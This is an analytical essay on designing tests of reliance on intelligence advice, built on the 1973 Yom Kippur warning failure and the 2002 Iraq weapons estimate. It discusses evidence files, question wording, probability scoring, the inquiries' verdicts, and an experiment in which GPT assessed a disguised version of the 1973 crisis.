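Egypt and Syria attacked Israel at about two in the afternoon on 6 October 1973, which was Yom Kippur, the Jewish day of atonement. The Israeli army had only started calling up its reservists that morning. More than 2,600 Israeli soldiers died in the 19 days that followed. The Cuban estimate of 1962 went wrong partly because the best reports arrived a few days too late. In 1973 Israeli and American analysts had most of the best reports in time, discussed them and still judged war unlikely. In a joint review that December, the American agencies called the intelligence "plentiful, ominous, and often accurate", according to CIA's *President Nixon and the Role of Intelligence in the 1973 Arab-Israeli War* (2013), a collection of essays accompanying newly declassified documents.

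This case can test reliance because advice to expect war would have been right, but the people who needed it had strong reasons to reject it.

### What analysts had before the attack

Israel's military intelligence directorate, Aman, wrote the national assessments. General Eli Zeira ran it. The Mossad, the foreign intelligence service under Zvi Zamir, ran agents abroad but had no formal responsibility for analysis. Much of what the two services and the Americans knew is now public, through the CIA's collection and through a large release by the Israel State Archive in 2023, which Lappin, in *The evolution of Israeli intelligence*, summarises. The main warning signs arrived in this order:

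| Date in 1973 | Evidence | Who had it |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-September | A source describes Syrian movements towards the Golan Heights as war preparations disguised as training, under a joint plan with Egypt | A few American readers |
| About 25 September | King Hussein of Jordan tells Prime Minister Golda Meir that Syrian units are in position and their preparations complete | Meir and a small Israeli circle |
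| 29 September | A source sets out a Syrian plan to attack with at least four divisions on an 80-kilometre front | A few American readers |
| 1 October | Egypt begins a large military exercise | Both countries |
| Night of 4–5 October | Israel intercepts news that the families of Soviet advisers are leaving Syria | Israel |
| By 5 October | Aerial photographs show Egyptian equipment for crossing the Suez Canal | Israel |
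| Night of 5–6 October | Ashraf Marwan, an Egyptian source, warns the head of the Mossad of war the next day | Israel |

Anyone who compiles this list today knows which reports to pick, and the result makes war look close to certain. The analysts also had plenty of reassuring material. Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, had been threatening war for two years. He had announced that 1971 would be the year of decision, and the year passed without one. The Arab armies had held exercises near the canal and the Golan before. On 3 October the CIA circulated a Syrian officer's view that the build-up was defensive.

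An evidence file must also cover the theory that Israelis later called the "concept". Egypt wanted to regain the Sinai, which Israel had captured in 1967, but the Israeli air force was too strong. Aman therefore expected Sadat to wait until the Soviet bloc gave him advanced strike aircraft, or surface-to-surface missiles that could reach deep into Israel. It also expected that Syria would not fight without Egypt. Aman saw no sign that Egypt had the weapons it needed, so it gave war a low probability.

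The concept rested on good sources and had apparently passed several tests, but it was out of date. During 1972 Sadat had decided on a smaller war with the weapons he already had. His troops would cross the canal under cover of air-defence missiles, take limited ground and force the great powers to negotiate. Zamir later said he had passed on information about this change, and Zeira denied it. If Zamir was right, his information may be the most valuable item in the file, because a participant without it has good grounds for believing the concept.

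The CIA's collection traced both the concept and the belief that Israel would have at least 48 hours' warning to the lessons of the 1967 war. The Federation of American Scientists' *An Intelligence History of the 1973 Arab-Israeli War* reported that the Israeli journalist Amir Oren called both attributions errors. A test that repeated them would present the concept as a prejudice left over from 1967, although Aman drew much of it from later intelligence. It is safer to give participants the reports behind the concept and see whether they reach it themselves.

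### The last assessments

Meir's office held two meetings on 5 October. At the first, Zeira said that the Egyptian and Syrian preparations arose mainly from fear of Israel. David Elazar, the army's chief of staff, agreed that no attack was coming and assumed that an attack would produce better indicators. Moshe Dayan, the defence minister, reported the crossing equipment and suggested telling the Americans that Syria was planning to attack. At the second meeting Zeira still did not expect war, but Lappin also quotes him as seeing a high probability that the two countries intended "limited offensive operations".

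That phrase makes the test question harder to write. If the question is "Will Egypt and Syria attack?", Zeira's answer could be marked correct. The American assessment was similarly ambiguous. After news of the fighting had reached Washington on 6 October, the committee that watched for signs of war found no hard evidence of a major coordinated offensive but thought a raid or other small action possible. The question therefore needs to specify a scale and a deadline, as in "Will at least one Egyptian division cross the Suez Canal by the end of 8 October?"

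The CIA's judgements barely changed in the final week. On 30 September Henry Kissinger, the new secretary of state, asked for quick assessments. The CIA thought the military moves looked "very ominous", but believed that Sadat was using political and economic pressure because the Arabs were not ready to fight. The State Department's analysts called the chances of an attack "dubious". On the day of the attack, the CIA judged in its bulletin that neither side appeared bent on starting a war, and that starting one would be "suicidal" for Syria.

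These views were less independent of Aman's than they look. American analysts assumed that Israel would detect any major attack on itself, and they found it hard to disagree with Israel's judgement. They were relying on an adviser with an excellent record, on the one occasion when it was badly wrong. A researcher who wants to know what the evidence supported therefore can't count the two countries' agreement as two independent opinions.

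The builder also has to choose whose information the participant sees. Kissinger had private warnings from the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, that the Arabs were serious, but he did not pass them to the CIA. In Israel, the intelligence officer of Northern Command, Hagai Mann, never heard about Hussein's meeting with Meir. Yet Mann concluded from the Syrian reinforcements that war was coming, and the navy's intelligence chief reached a similar view from Egyptian naval movements. Both had seen less of the secret material than Aman's research department, and it may have helped that they were less exposed to the high-grade sources behind the concept. Giving one group of participants Mann's file and another the research department's would show whether the extra material helped or hurt.

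### The alarm in the spring

Israel had already had a war scare that year. In May Elazar predicted war and the army raised its readiness, though Aman disagreed with him. No attack came, and Zeira's officers at Aman gained credibility that they still had in October.

The spring evidence was also alarming. CIA sources had access to at least some of Syria's plans for an assault on the Golan. A report of 14 May cited knowledgeable Egyptians who now thought it "unrealistic and naive" to believe that Sadat was bluffing. Three days later a National Intelligence Estimate judged major fighting unlikely "in the next few weeks". It added that Sadat might find military action irresistible if diplomacy disappointed him again, and that he could trap himself by building up an atmosphere of crisis.

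This makes the spring case a good one to pair with October. The leaders, the terrain and much of the evidence are the same, but the outcome is different. An aid that raises the alarm both times is wrong in May and right in October, and so is a participant who always follows it. Using both cases therefore keeps a test from rewarding mere pessimism, though only people who can tell the two files apart will do well on both. If a panel that doesn't know the outcomes puts the chance of war at 25 per cent for each, nobody can reasonably tell them apart, and differences in scores will mostly be due to luck.

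A researcher could also use Aman's actual reassurance as the aid's advice in both cases, since it was correct in the spring and wrong in the autumn. Participants who saw the advice succeed in May would be tempted to trust it in October, as Israeli leaders were, but they should not trust it because of that one success. Suppose that war follows one alarm in ten. Someone who dismisses every alarm without reading the evidence is then right 90 per cent of the time. If a skilled analyst is also right 90 per cent of the time, one correct dismissal gives no evidence of which of them is giving the advice.

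The forecast period needs to be chosen carefully because it can change the correct answer. War began 142 days after the May estimate, so for the same file, the correct answer to "Will Egypt attack?" is no if the period is thirty days and yes if it is six months.

Egypt did not attack in May, but the reason is uncertain. In the CIA's collection, Harold Ford writes that Sadat staged a false scare to make Israel less watchful. Matthew Penney, in the same volume, mentions negotiations that had "seemingly averted" an Egyptian attack. If Ford is right, an aid that predicted war was misled by a deception. If a real attack was called off, the aid may have assessed Egyptian intentions accurately even though its prediction was wrong. Test designers can confidently record "no attack in May" as the outcome, but they should be cautious about treating the warnings as bad analysis.

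### GPT reads a disguised 1973

Around the war's fiftieth anniversary, the Israeli researchers Itai Brun and Tehilla Shwartz-Altshuler gave a language model a disguised version of the crisis. They described the experiment in the Israel Democracy Institute's *Yom Kippur War*, a short article that first ran in a newspaper in 2023. Brun had headed analysis in Israeli military intelligence from 2011 to 2015, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Ex-No. 2 in IDF intel. talks war*.

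Brun and Shwartz-Altshuler ran three series of simulations, with about ten runs in each. One series drew on the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941 and another on the Yom Kippur War. The third used an invented crisis in which Syria fired a surface-to-surface missile at Israel in 2014. They varied the runs within each series to test how GPT handled irrelevant information, whether it knew the events, and whether it fell back on stock answers.

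To mask the case, they left out the names of the countries and organisations and built an imaginary world of similar complexity. Each simulation opened with basic facts about this world. They then gave GPT raw intelligence in a series of time steps and asked it what the information meant. In some runs they also gave it an expert's assessment that conflicted with the reports.

Given the Yom Kippur material, GPT assessed that war was becoming more likely and recommended immediate defensive measures, but it never predicted that war would come the next day. It also identified contradictions between the reports and the expert's view. Brun and Shwartz-Altshuler thought it performed about as well as an analyst with several years' experience, and they argued that it could test one conception after another without a human's emotional attachment to any of them.

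A forecast of "rising" danger is hard to score. A rise from 5 to 15 per cent would fit it, and Zeira could have accepted 15 per cent without giving up his view that war was improbable. The article gives no probabilities, so nobody can compare GPT's judgement with his.

The designers also knew how events in 1973 turned out when they chose the reports and put them in order. They included irrelevant material, but they had to decide how much, and a real intelligence desk receives far more than any simulation. If the reports grew more ominous from step to step, a simple count of hostile troop movements would have risen too. Brun and Shwartz-Altshuler wrote that such a system can make connections "even without the benefit of hindsight", and the model may have lacked it, but people with hindsight prepared its evidence.

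GPT may have recognised the war even though the names had been changed. Changing them did not hide that two allied states massed troops on two borders of a third and called it an exercise, or that the families of a superpower's advisers then went home. GPT had probably read many accounts of these events. Training data can contaminate any retrospective test in this way, so Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, used a conflict that began after their models' training had ended. GPT failed to name the day of the attack, which is weak evidence that it was not simply recalling the war. It could still have leaned towards predicting war because the story resembled others that ended in war. Brun and Shwartz-Altshuler varied the runs to test for familiarity, but they did not report what those variations showed.

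All three series also concerned an attack, so a model that always advised caution would have appeared to do well in each. However, GPT lowered its estimate of the danger when the reports became reassuring, even though the expert in the scenario was alarmed, which is evidence against that explanation. A masked version of spring 1973, when no attack came, would be a much better test.

No analyst received GPT's advice, so the study can't show whether people would have relied on it appropriately. In the runs with an expert, a simulated human advised the model, which provides a little evidence about how readily GPT defers to an expert. The comparison with an experienced analyst appears to be the designers' own impression, since they mention no group of analysts who worked through the same reports. They warned that the model could get stuck in familiar patterns or make false connections from past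 "experience".

Brun and Shwartz-Altshuler called the work preliminary, and no fuller paper with the prompts and transcripts appears to have followed. DRA Lab's *A Seat at the Table* lists a later lecture by Brun subtitled "Can ChatGPT break the Conception?" Their experiment suggests that researchers can turn the 1973 case into a masked, staged exercise at modest cost. Testing reliance would require adding analysts and some runs in which the model was wrong.

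### Whom the Agranat Commission blamed

In November 1973, the Israeli government set up a commission of inquiry under Shimon Agranat, the head of the Supreme Court. According to Jewish Virtual Library's *The Agranat Commission*, its mandate covered the intelligence available before the war, the decisions military and civilian authorities made in response, and the army's readiness and early operations.

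In its interim report of April 1974, the Agranat Commission found that Aman's leaders had clung to the concept and explained away the signs against it. The commission recommended removing Zeira; Arieh Shalev, his head of research; and Yona Bendman, the head of the Egyptian branch. Elazar, the chief of staff, also lost his post. The commission cleared Meir and Dayan of direct responsibility, which caused an outcry, and Meir resigned that month.

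*Who Should Provide Israel with Strategic Warning?* (Roll, 2025) reports that the Agranat Commission considered Aman's dominance of national assessment a primary cause of the failure. The commission wanted an intelligence adviser for the prime minister, a stronger research unit in the foreign ministry and a new one in the Mossad. It also wanted Aman to keep to military questions. Most of these changes did not last.

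These findings do not settle how a researcher should mark a participant who put the probability of war at 30 per cent. The Agranat Commission found that Aman had been wrong to call war improbable, but it did not say what the right probability was. The American review of December 1973 harshly criticised the conclusions, but judged that the evidence had not been conclusive and that what seemed clear after the war "could not, seem so clear then". A participant who answered 30 per cent on 4 October could cite the American review in defence, but the commission's finding might count against that answer.

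Another difficulty is that the politicians also had some of the evidence. Meir had heard Hussein's warning herself, and Dayan told the meeting of 5 October about the crossing equipment. Kissinger later wrote that every American policymaker had known all the facts. According to Ginsburg's *New Yom Kippur War testimony details the failures*, minutes released decades later show that Dayan and the two intelligence chiefs all sidestepped responsibility when they testified. In *Not by intelligence failure alone* (2020), Hacohen, a retired Israeli general, objects to the habit of blaming intelligence for the whole disaster. The Jerusalem Post's *Yom Kippur War*, an opinion piece from September 2026, still takes the older view and blames Zeira's confidence in his own assessment.

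Zeira defended himself by separating what the enemy could do from what it intended. Aman, he argued, had reported correctly that the Egyptian and Syrian armies were ready for war, and that should have been enough for the government to call up the reserves. As a defence of Aman this is weak, because records show that its leaders willingly gave assessments of intentions as well. But it points to a real ambiguity in the marking. If a call-up costs C, and an attack on an unprepared army adds a loss of L, a government that compares the two should mobilise when the probability of war, p, satisfies

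$$p > \frac{C}{L}$$

If being caught unprepared is twenty times as costly as a call-up, the threshold is 5 per cent. An analyst who says "10 per cent, so war is unlikely" and a minister who mobilises on hearing it can both be right. (The same minister would have mobilised in the spring, and would have had to explain the bill.)

A test should ask for the probability of war and the recommended action separately. If an aid rates war unlikely but recommends mobilising, its advice is good on the action and apparently bad on the probability, and a single reliance score won't show which part the participant followed. The Agranat Commission's finding against the analysts mainly concerns the probability. Criticism of Meir and Dayan is largely about the action, so a researcher who relies entirely on the commission's verdict leaves the action unscored.

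### The listening devices

Israeli leaders also took comfort from eavesdropping devices that Israel had planted in Egypt, which Israelis call the "special means". Many of the details are still secret. Uri Bar-Joseph, a former Israeli intelligence analyst who became a leading historian of the war, believes the devices could pick up telephone and cable traffic and even conversations in the rooms where they were placed, according to The Wilson Quarterly (2014). Meir and Dayan were sure that the devices would alert them to any Arab move. But Egypt had got hold of one a few months earlier, and afterwards only Zeira could authorise switching the others on.

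Zeira told the commission that the devices were his insurance in case his analysts were wrong. Several of his subordinates wanted to use them when the Egyptian exercise began on 1 October. Israel Hayom's *The 'ears of the country' weren't listening* gives Bar-Joseph's account that Zeira refused because he feared losing the devices and was convinced that there would be no war. Declassified testimony reported in Israel Hayom's *IDF 'special devices' in Egypt turned off before 1973 war, documents show* supports the account of the refusal. It shows that Menachem Digli, who headed the collection department, asked repeatedly and was refused each time.

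Whether the devices stayed off the whole time is less clear. In some accounts they ran for a few hours several days before the war and picked up nothing unusual. Raz, in *The Voice is Dayan's Voice*, distinguishes three questions that critics often conflate: whether and when anyone used the devices, whether Zeira deliberately let Elazar and Dayan believe that they were working, and how likely they were to give a useful warning. The third is important to any claim that turning on the devices would have prevented the surprise, because Egypt was hiding its plans from many of its own officers, and the devices could help only if they picked up someone who knew those plans.

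These disputes affect how much silence should have counted as evidence against war, much as the U-2 flight paths affected how much a lack of photographs should have counted in Cuba. If an official starts at a 20 per cent chance of war, and a full week of listening would catch the preparations 80 per cent of the time with no false alarms, silence lowers the probability to just under 5 per cent. If the devices ran for only a few hours, with a 10 per cent chance of catching anything, silence lowers it only to about 18 per cent. If they were off, it stays at 20 per cent.

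If Dayan thought the devices were running, he could reasonably have been much calmer than the officer who knew they weren't. A file that records "nothing unusual from the special means" would put the participant in Dayan's position, and adding the refusals would put the participant in Digli's. A researcher could also give the participant the full record and use an aid that treats the silence as the result of a week of listening. A careful reader could catch that mistake on 5 October without knowing what happened the next day.

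The main evidence here is testimony from witnesses who had reputations to protect. The quarrel was still going forty years later, when Israel Hayom reported that Yossi Langotsky, who had run the devices, had heckled Zeira at a conference. Press accounts of the testimony also need checking. ICT's *The Mossad Did Its Part*, which defends the Mossad's conduct, says that commentators quoted half a sentence and filled in the rest themselves. Anyone building a test from this case should work from the transcripts where the archive has released them.

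### The man who gave the date

Ashraf Marwan was a son-in-law of Egypt's former president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, and a close associate of Sadat. He had been giving the Mossad high-grade information for several years. On the night of 5 October he met Zamir in London and told him that war would begin the next day. The Israeli leadership ordered the call-up because of that warning, although Aman's leaders were still not certain that war was imminent.

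Marwan's warning allows two different tests, with cutoffs about half a day apart. On the evening of 5 October, the participant has to weigh troop movements, photographs and the Soviet departures against the concept. By the next morning, the question is largely whether to believe Marwan. That judgement makes a large difference under the formula from the CIA's Cuban replay, in which a lower reliability rating weakens the effect of a report. Suppose the participant starts with a 20 per cent probability of war, and such a warning, if reliable, is 20 times as likely before a war as otherwise. The probability rises to about 79 per cent if the warning's reliability is rated 0.9, but only to about 38 per cent if it is rated 0.3.

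Israelis have argued for decades about which rating he deserved. In September 2025 the newspaper Yedioth Ahronoth published an investigation, based on unpublished intelligence files, that concluded Marwan had worked for Egypt all along. According to Ynet's *Egypt praises 1973 Yom Kippur war spy after Israeli report*, the investigation found that from late August he took part in meetings at which Sadat and the Syrian president settled on 6 October. It found that he kept the date from his handlers and sent false reports with other dates, as well as assessments that there would be no war. His final warning was late and vague. The newspaper also published remarks by the late Shlomo Gazit, who rebuilt Aman after the war, calling Marwan the central cog in Egypt's deception.

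The Mossad dismissed the investigation as baseless. In 2023 it had released documents on Marwan's warning, and its chief, David Barnea, had denied that Marwan was a double agent, according to Middle East Eye's *Israel*. Brookings' *How Israel ignored its most valuable spy* says that Zeira promoted the accusation after he retired, to clear his own service of negligence. That motive is a fair reason to distrust Zeira on the subject, but it does not discredit files that came to light much later.

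In December 2026, Mohamed Rashad, a former senior official of Egyptian intelligence, said that Marwan had not misled Israel about the date, and cited Zamir's cable to Meir as proof, as Al-Zanini (2026) reported in *Former Deputy Head of Intelligence* for the Egyptian site Masrawy. This contradicted an Israeli newspaper that had credited Egypt with a brilliant deception. Rashad's point does not settle where Marwan's loyalty lay. A double agent might have given a true warning when it was almost too late to use, in order to keep the Mossad's trust, while a loyal agent might have been late because he learned the date late. The main question is whether Marwan knew the date in August, which the cable from London doesn't show.

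Most of this argument dates from after the evidence file's cutoff. In October 1973 the desk had Marwan's record, which included excellent documents and earlier warnings of war that had not come true, one of them from that spring. Participants should get that record and nothing about the later argument. The 2025 investigation is still relevant to the builder because it describes false reports from the weeks before the war. If Aman received those reports, they belong in the file as reassuring evidence, and a file built before 2025 without them would make Aman's calm harder to understand.

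"Will war begin on 6 October?" has a firm answer whoever Marwan was working for, but researchers could not defend any answer to "Is this source under hostile control?" An aid might recommend discounting his warning because he could be a double agent, and that suspicion could prove correct even though war broke out. A participant who overrode the aid and expected war would score well on the outcome, but nobody could yet say whether that participant had judged the source correctly.

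## Iraq's weapons of mass destruction, 2002

In October 2002, American intelligence agencies told Congress that Saddam Hussein's government had chemical and biological weapons, and most of the agencies thought it was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The United States and Britain invaded the following March, and searchers then found almost none of what the agencies had described. Intelligence agencies had missed the missiles in Cuba in 1962 and the attack in the Sinai in October 1973, so a participant who believes every alarm would do well on those cases but badly on this one.

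Four large official inquiries, two American and two British, have since examined the mistake. They disagree about what the analysts should have said instead. In *Why Intelligence Fails*, the political scientist Robert Jervis (2010) called the consensus that emerged from the early inquiries almost as flawed as the original estimates.

### The October estimate

During a debate about military action in September 2002, senators asked for a National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. The intelligence agencies had never written one devoted to Iraq's weapons, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The Rapid Production of the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate*, and their last full joint assessment dated from December 2000. They delivered the new estimate on 1 October.

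The summary, released later as the US Intelligence Community's *Key Judgments* (2002), states that "Baghdad has chemical and biological weapons". It estimated that the chemical stockpile was probably at least 100 tonnes and possibly 500, with much of it added in the past year, but acknowledged "little specific information" about it. It described a biological programme larger in most respects than before the 1991 Gulf War, with mobile factories that could evade detection. Most agencies thought that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme around December 1998, when United Nations inspectors left, and could probably build a weapon between 2007 and 2009 without buying nuclear material abroad. Iraq was also deploying missiles that flew further than the 150 kilometres the UN allowed.

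The agencies attached high confidence to the claim that Iraq possessed chemical and biological weapons, and moderate confidence to the nuclear judgement. Three offices dissented on particular points:

- The State Department's intelligence bureau, known as INR, found the evidence "inadequate" to show that Iraq was pursuing a comprehensive nuclear programme. It did not say that there was no programme.
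- The Department of Energy agreed that the nuclear programme was under way, but thought that a set of aluminium tubes, the main evidence for it, was probably meant for something else.
- Air Force intelligence doubted that Iraq's small drones were mainly for spreading chemical or biological agents.

The key judgments record no dissent from the claim that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons.

On 4 October the government published a public version, CIA's *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (2002). Its first sentence is almost identical to the secret version's but omits the words "We judge that". The Australian Parliament's *A comparison of the Key Judgements of the NIE Document* marks everything else the public text left out. A researcher could give half the participants the hedged version as the aid's advice and the other half the unhedged version. The evidence would be the same,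 so any difference in reliance would come from the wording.

After the invasion, a large search team called the Iraq Survey Group inspected sites, examined documents and interviewed people. The WMD Commission, which President Bush appointed under Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb, compared the group's findings with the estimate in its 2005 *Case Study*. The group found no sign that Iraq had tried to revive its nuclear weapons programme after 1991, no biological stockpiles or mobile factories, and no substantial chemical stockpiles. The agencies had been right about little except the range of the missiles.

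### Five questions with different answers

"Did Iraq have weapons of mass destruction?" is a poor test question because it combines at least five claims. These claims turned out differently, and historians are more certain about some than others.

| Question, at 1 October 2002 | The estimate | Answer now | How firmly settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does Iraq hold 100 tonnes or more of chemical agent? | Probably | No | Very firmly |
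| Did Iraq want the aluminium tubes for enriching uranium? | Yes, with two dissents | No, for rockets | Firmly, with loose ends |
| Does Iraq have mobile biological factories? | Yes | No | Firmly |
| Does Saddam intend to resume weapons work if sanctions end? | He remains intent on nuclear weapons | Probably yes | Weakly |
| Do Iraq's new missiles exceed 150 kilometres? | Yes | Yes | Very firmly |

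The stockpile question needs to specify a quantity, because "no substantial stockpiles" does not mean none. In *Trapped by a Mindset*, Tracey says analysts should have compared five hypotheses, one of which was that Iraq had kept some banned weapons by accident. If the question were whether Iraq had any chemical weapons, a few forgotten shells would make "yes" the right answer. Using the estimate's own lower figure of 100 tonnes as the threshold avoids this problem.

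The aluminium tubes are the best of the five tests of reliance, because two groups of government experts drew opposite conclusions from the same evidence and a careful participant could tell which had the better case. In 2001 Iraq tried to buy thousands of tubes made of a high-strength aluminium alloy. The CIA thought they were rotors for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The Department of Energy, which had the government's main nuclear expertise, thought they suited centrifuges badly and were more likely bodies for an 81-millimetre artillery rocket. The tubes had the same dimensions and material as those in rockets Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996.

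An Army centre with expertise in conventional weapons then wrongly told the CIA that the tubes were poor choices for rockets, which made the CIA more confident. A participant would have had good reason to defer to the centre, so the file has to include its opinion. The Energy Department was right about the tubes but wrong about the programme, so a participant who always followed it would get one of the two answers wrong.

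CIA analysts also thought it suspicious that Iraq had bought the tubes through intermediaries. But sanctions banned such imports for ordinary weapons as well, and Iraq used front companies even for legitimate goods. Suppose Iraq would have used intermediaries for 95 per cent of centrifuge-part purchases and 90 per cent of rocket-part purchases. The likelihood ratio in the formula from the CIA's Cuban replay is then about 1.06, which raises a 50 per cent chance of a nuclear purpose to only 51 per cent. If an aid treated the secrecy as strong evidence, participants could catch the mistake from the file alone.

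The Survey Group concluded that rockets were the best explanation for the tubes, though some evidence didn't fit well. In the last months before the war, Iraq was accepting lower-quality, Iraqi-made tubes for the same rockets while still trying to import tubes made to a much stricter specification. The group attributed this to bureaucratic inefficiency and engineers' fear of their superiors. That explanation is plausible, and nobody found a centrifuge design that used the tubes, but it remains the group's inference.

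Nearly everything the agencies were told about mobile factories came from one Iraqi handled by German intelligence, codenamed Curveball, who had made it up. How well participants can judge this depends on how the file describes its sources. American analysts received summaries of German summaries, and in general, according to Jervis, descriptions of the same source could vary between reports, so analysts overestimated how many sources they had. A file that labels every report "Curveball" gives participants help that the analysts lacked. The National Security Archive's collection includes a CIA and Defense Intelligence Agency evaluation of two specialised tractor-trailers, but the agencies wrote it after the invasion, so it can't go in the file.

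Whether Saddam meant to restart his weapons programmes is much harder to score. The WMD Commission reports only "indications" that he remained interested in nuclear weapons once sanctions ended. Jervis wrote in 2010 that Saddam appeared to hope to restart the programmes, but in his 2017 review of the British inquiry, *The mother of all post-mortems*, he wrote that Saddam had planned to. The invasion also made it impossible to see what Saddam would have done. A researcher could still ask participants about Saddam's intentions, but should leave the answers out of the reliance score.

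The missile question may look too dull to include. Its value is that the agencies were right. Without it, a participant who has absorbed the popular moral of the Iraq war, that the spies exaggerated everything, can reject every piece of advice and score perfectly. (The estimate also suspected that Iraq had hidden up to a few dozen longer-range Scud-type missiles. That needs a question of its own.)

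### Four inquiries

The Senate committee reported in July 2004, as did a British review under Lord Butler, a former head of the civil service. The Silberman-Robb commission followed in 2005, and Sir John Chilcot's broader inquiry into Britain's role in the war reported in 2016. All four concluded that the assessments expressed too much certainty, and none found good evidence that would have shown the analysts the truth.

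Reviews of the case disagree about how wrong the analysts were, given the evidence they had. The Senate committee was the harshest. It found many of the conclusions "not supported by the intelligence", accused the agencies of groupthink, and described a layering effect, in which analysts built new assessments on old ones without carrying the doubts forward. Jervis, who quotes these findings, objected that the committee almost always equated reasonable inferences with correct ones. Analysts rarely have a document that states the answer, so they have to go beyond their reports, and the committee wrote as if doing so were illegitimate.

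Butler's gentler review found that the Joint Intelligence Committee, which writes Britain's national assessments, had relied on some agents' reports more than was justified. But according to Davies and Gustafson's *Weighing the Evidence* (2017), Butler often stressed that the committee's conclusions of September 2002 were far from unreasonable.

The WMD Commission took a middle position. It blamed analysts for letting their suspicion that Iraq still had weapons harden until they demanded proof that it had none, and for accepting evidence with flaws they could have found at the time. It did not blame them for having the suspicion, given Iraq's record, or for failing to learn a secret that only a handful of Saddam's advisers knew. It concluded that they "should have been less wrong" and more candid about what they did not know.

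Chilcot's report is the least useful of the four for marking an analyst's answer because it is largely about the decision to go to war. Its best-known finding is that Britain had not exhausted the diplomatic options. Neither British inquiry was ruling on the American estimate. The British committee had been more cautious than the Americans about the tubes, saying that no definitive intelligence tied them to a nuclear programme. A participant who works from the American file but is marked against Butler's verdict would therefore be judged on a different assessment from the one they read.

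Neither of the two American inquiries found evidence of political pressure. The WMD Commission reported that analysts "universally asserted" that pressure had never changed their judgements. When a former CIA official told Senate staff that some people always feel pushed, the interviewer replied that the committee could not find any of them. The Chilcot report, as Jervis describes it, shows that British ministers exaggerated the case in public, dismissed the remaining doubts and pushed the agencies into publishing dossiers. This shows how politicians used the assessments but leaves open whether they also influenced the content.

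The inquiries' limited scope weakens any conclusion drawn from their not addressing this. In *Team B Intelligence Coups*, Mitchell (2006) objected that the investigators concentrated on the official agencies and largely passed over small outside units that gave their own readings of the intelligence directly to policymakers. One of these was a Pentagon cell set up after the attacks of September 2001. According to Jervis, Republicans also resisted letting the official investigations examine how the administration had presented intelligence to the public.

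None of the four verdicts seems to include a probability, so a researcher who wants to score a participant's "65 per cent" against any of them has to assign that verdict a probability.

### Wrong, overconfident and mostly reasonable

Jervis accepted that the analysts made serious mistakes. They never asked whether Saddam had changed course in the 1990s. They treated Iraqi deception as a fact, so they counted finding nothing as proof of good hiding. They did not notice that their case came largely from their general picture of Iraq, with little from recent reports. Secretary of State Colin Powell's February 2003 address to the UN quoted intercepted orders to remove all traces of forbidden weapons from military sites. Jervis remarked that anyone who intercepted the same words in Canada would rightly have drawn a very different conclusion.

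Jervis still thought it was sensible to believe that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. Saddam had used poison gas, had hidden a large nuclear programme before 1991, had the money and scientists to start again, and obstructed inspectors even though this did him great harm. In fact, he had given up the weapons but wanted Iran and his enemies at home to keep fearing them, a policy that one of his generals called "deterrence by doubt". His scientists could not account for some missing anthrax because they had dumped it near one of his palaces and were afraid to tell him. Jervis argued that nobody would have believed this story before the war, and that nobody proposed it, including opponents of the invasion and analysts in the Arab world.

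So better methods would mainly have lowered the analysts' confidence. In his view, the most reasonable assessment was that Iraq "probably (but not certainly)" had active programmes and a small stockpile of chemical, and perhaps biological, weapons. The evidence was strong enough to find against Saddam in a civil suit, which requires only that a claim be more likely than not, but not to convict him in a criminal trial. Tracey is more critical of the analysts and thinks they should have used Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, but agrees that it would probably not have led them to conclude that Iraq had no weapons.

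This is the most useful statement of what judgement about Iraq was warranted, but it is one scholar's view, and there are good arguments against it.

The dissents show that people inside the government read the evidence better at the time, and this is plainly true of the tubes. It is less clear that INR had a better method. INR rejected the reports that Iraq was buying uranium from Niger, which later proved to rest on forged documents, but Jervis argued that it did so because the idea seemed implausible, since Iraq was bound to be caught. CIA analysts had gone wrong about the weapons by trusting their own sense of what was plausible. INR's sense was better about Niger, but someone building a test cannot assume that INR would be right on the next case.

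The weak sources are a more serious problem for Jervis. The WMD Commission complained that analysts could have discovered the flaws, and the October estimate included material from a source already known to be a fabricator. Photographs from 2001 contradicted Curveball's account of the mobile factories, but analysts attributed the mismatch to Iraqi deception. The claim that Iraq had added much of its chemical stockpile in the past year rested largely on satellite pictures of trucks at ammunition depots. The United States had more than doubled its satellite coverage of suspected weapons sites between 2001 and 2002, but analysts did not realise how much it had grown, so some of the apparent increase in activity may have been due only to the larger number of photographs.

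Jervis concedes that without Curveball the agencies could have said little about biological stockpiles, and that Curveball's reports also made them more confident in their chemical estimate. Without the fabricators' claims and the misread photographs, the remaining evidence on stockpiles is mostly Iraq's history and its behaviour towards inspectors. Jervis thought this was enough to conclude that Iraq "probably" had them. A panel that did not know the outcome might put the probability below 50 per cent, but this can only be tested by asking one.

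The evidence file should also include the testimony of Hussein Kamel, Saddam's son-in-law, which almost everybody overlooked. After defecting in 1995, he told interviewers that Iraq had destroyed its old chemical and biological material and that the programmes were moribund, but the public heard the opposite. Jervis could not explain why the agencies paid so little attention to Kamel, and pointed out that the inquiries had not asked.

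### How much did pressure matter?

*Fixing the Facts or Missing the Mark* (2011), from the Foreign Policy Research Institute, an American think tank, makes the fullest case among these sources that political pressure influenced the estimates. It argues from the documents rather than from analysts' own accounts. Until mid-2002, the agencies suspected that Iraq had kept some weapons but were frank about how little they knew. Then officials who had decided to confront Iraq began asking the same questions repeatedly, and the estimates grew more certain. No earlier estimate had put the chemical stockpile above 100 tonnes. The new ceiling of 500 tonnes was based on the size of Iraq's stockpile before the 1991 war, not on new reporting. The October estimate was also the first to state definitively that Iraq had biological weapons.

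Jervis answered the claim that political pressure caused the error by noting that intelligence services in countries that opposed the war apparently also believed Iraq had active programmes. The American agencies resisted heavy pressure to say that Saddam was working with al-Qaeda, so they could resist when they disagreed. The reports of mobile laboratories began in 2000 and the alarming reading of the tubes in the spring of 2001, both before the pressure became serious. David Kay, the first head of the Survey Group, testified that many analysts had apologised to him for being wrong and that none had blamed pressure.

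The testimony is the weakest part of this answer because, as Jervis acknowledged, an analyst might well prefer to have been honestly mistaken than to have given in to pressure. The foreign services are stronger evidence about the belief that Iraq had weapons, but they do not explain why the ceiling rose from 100 tonnes to 500 or why the doubts disappeared from the text. Pressure probably contributed a good deal to the confidence but little to the belief. Jervis came close to saying so when he wrote that the political atmosphere had encouraged excessive certainty.

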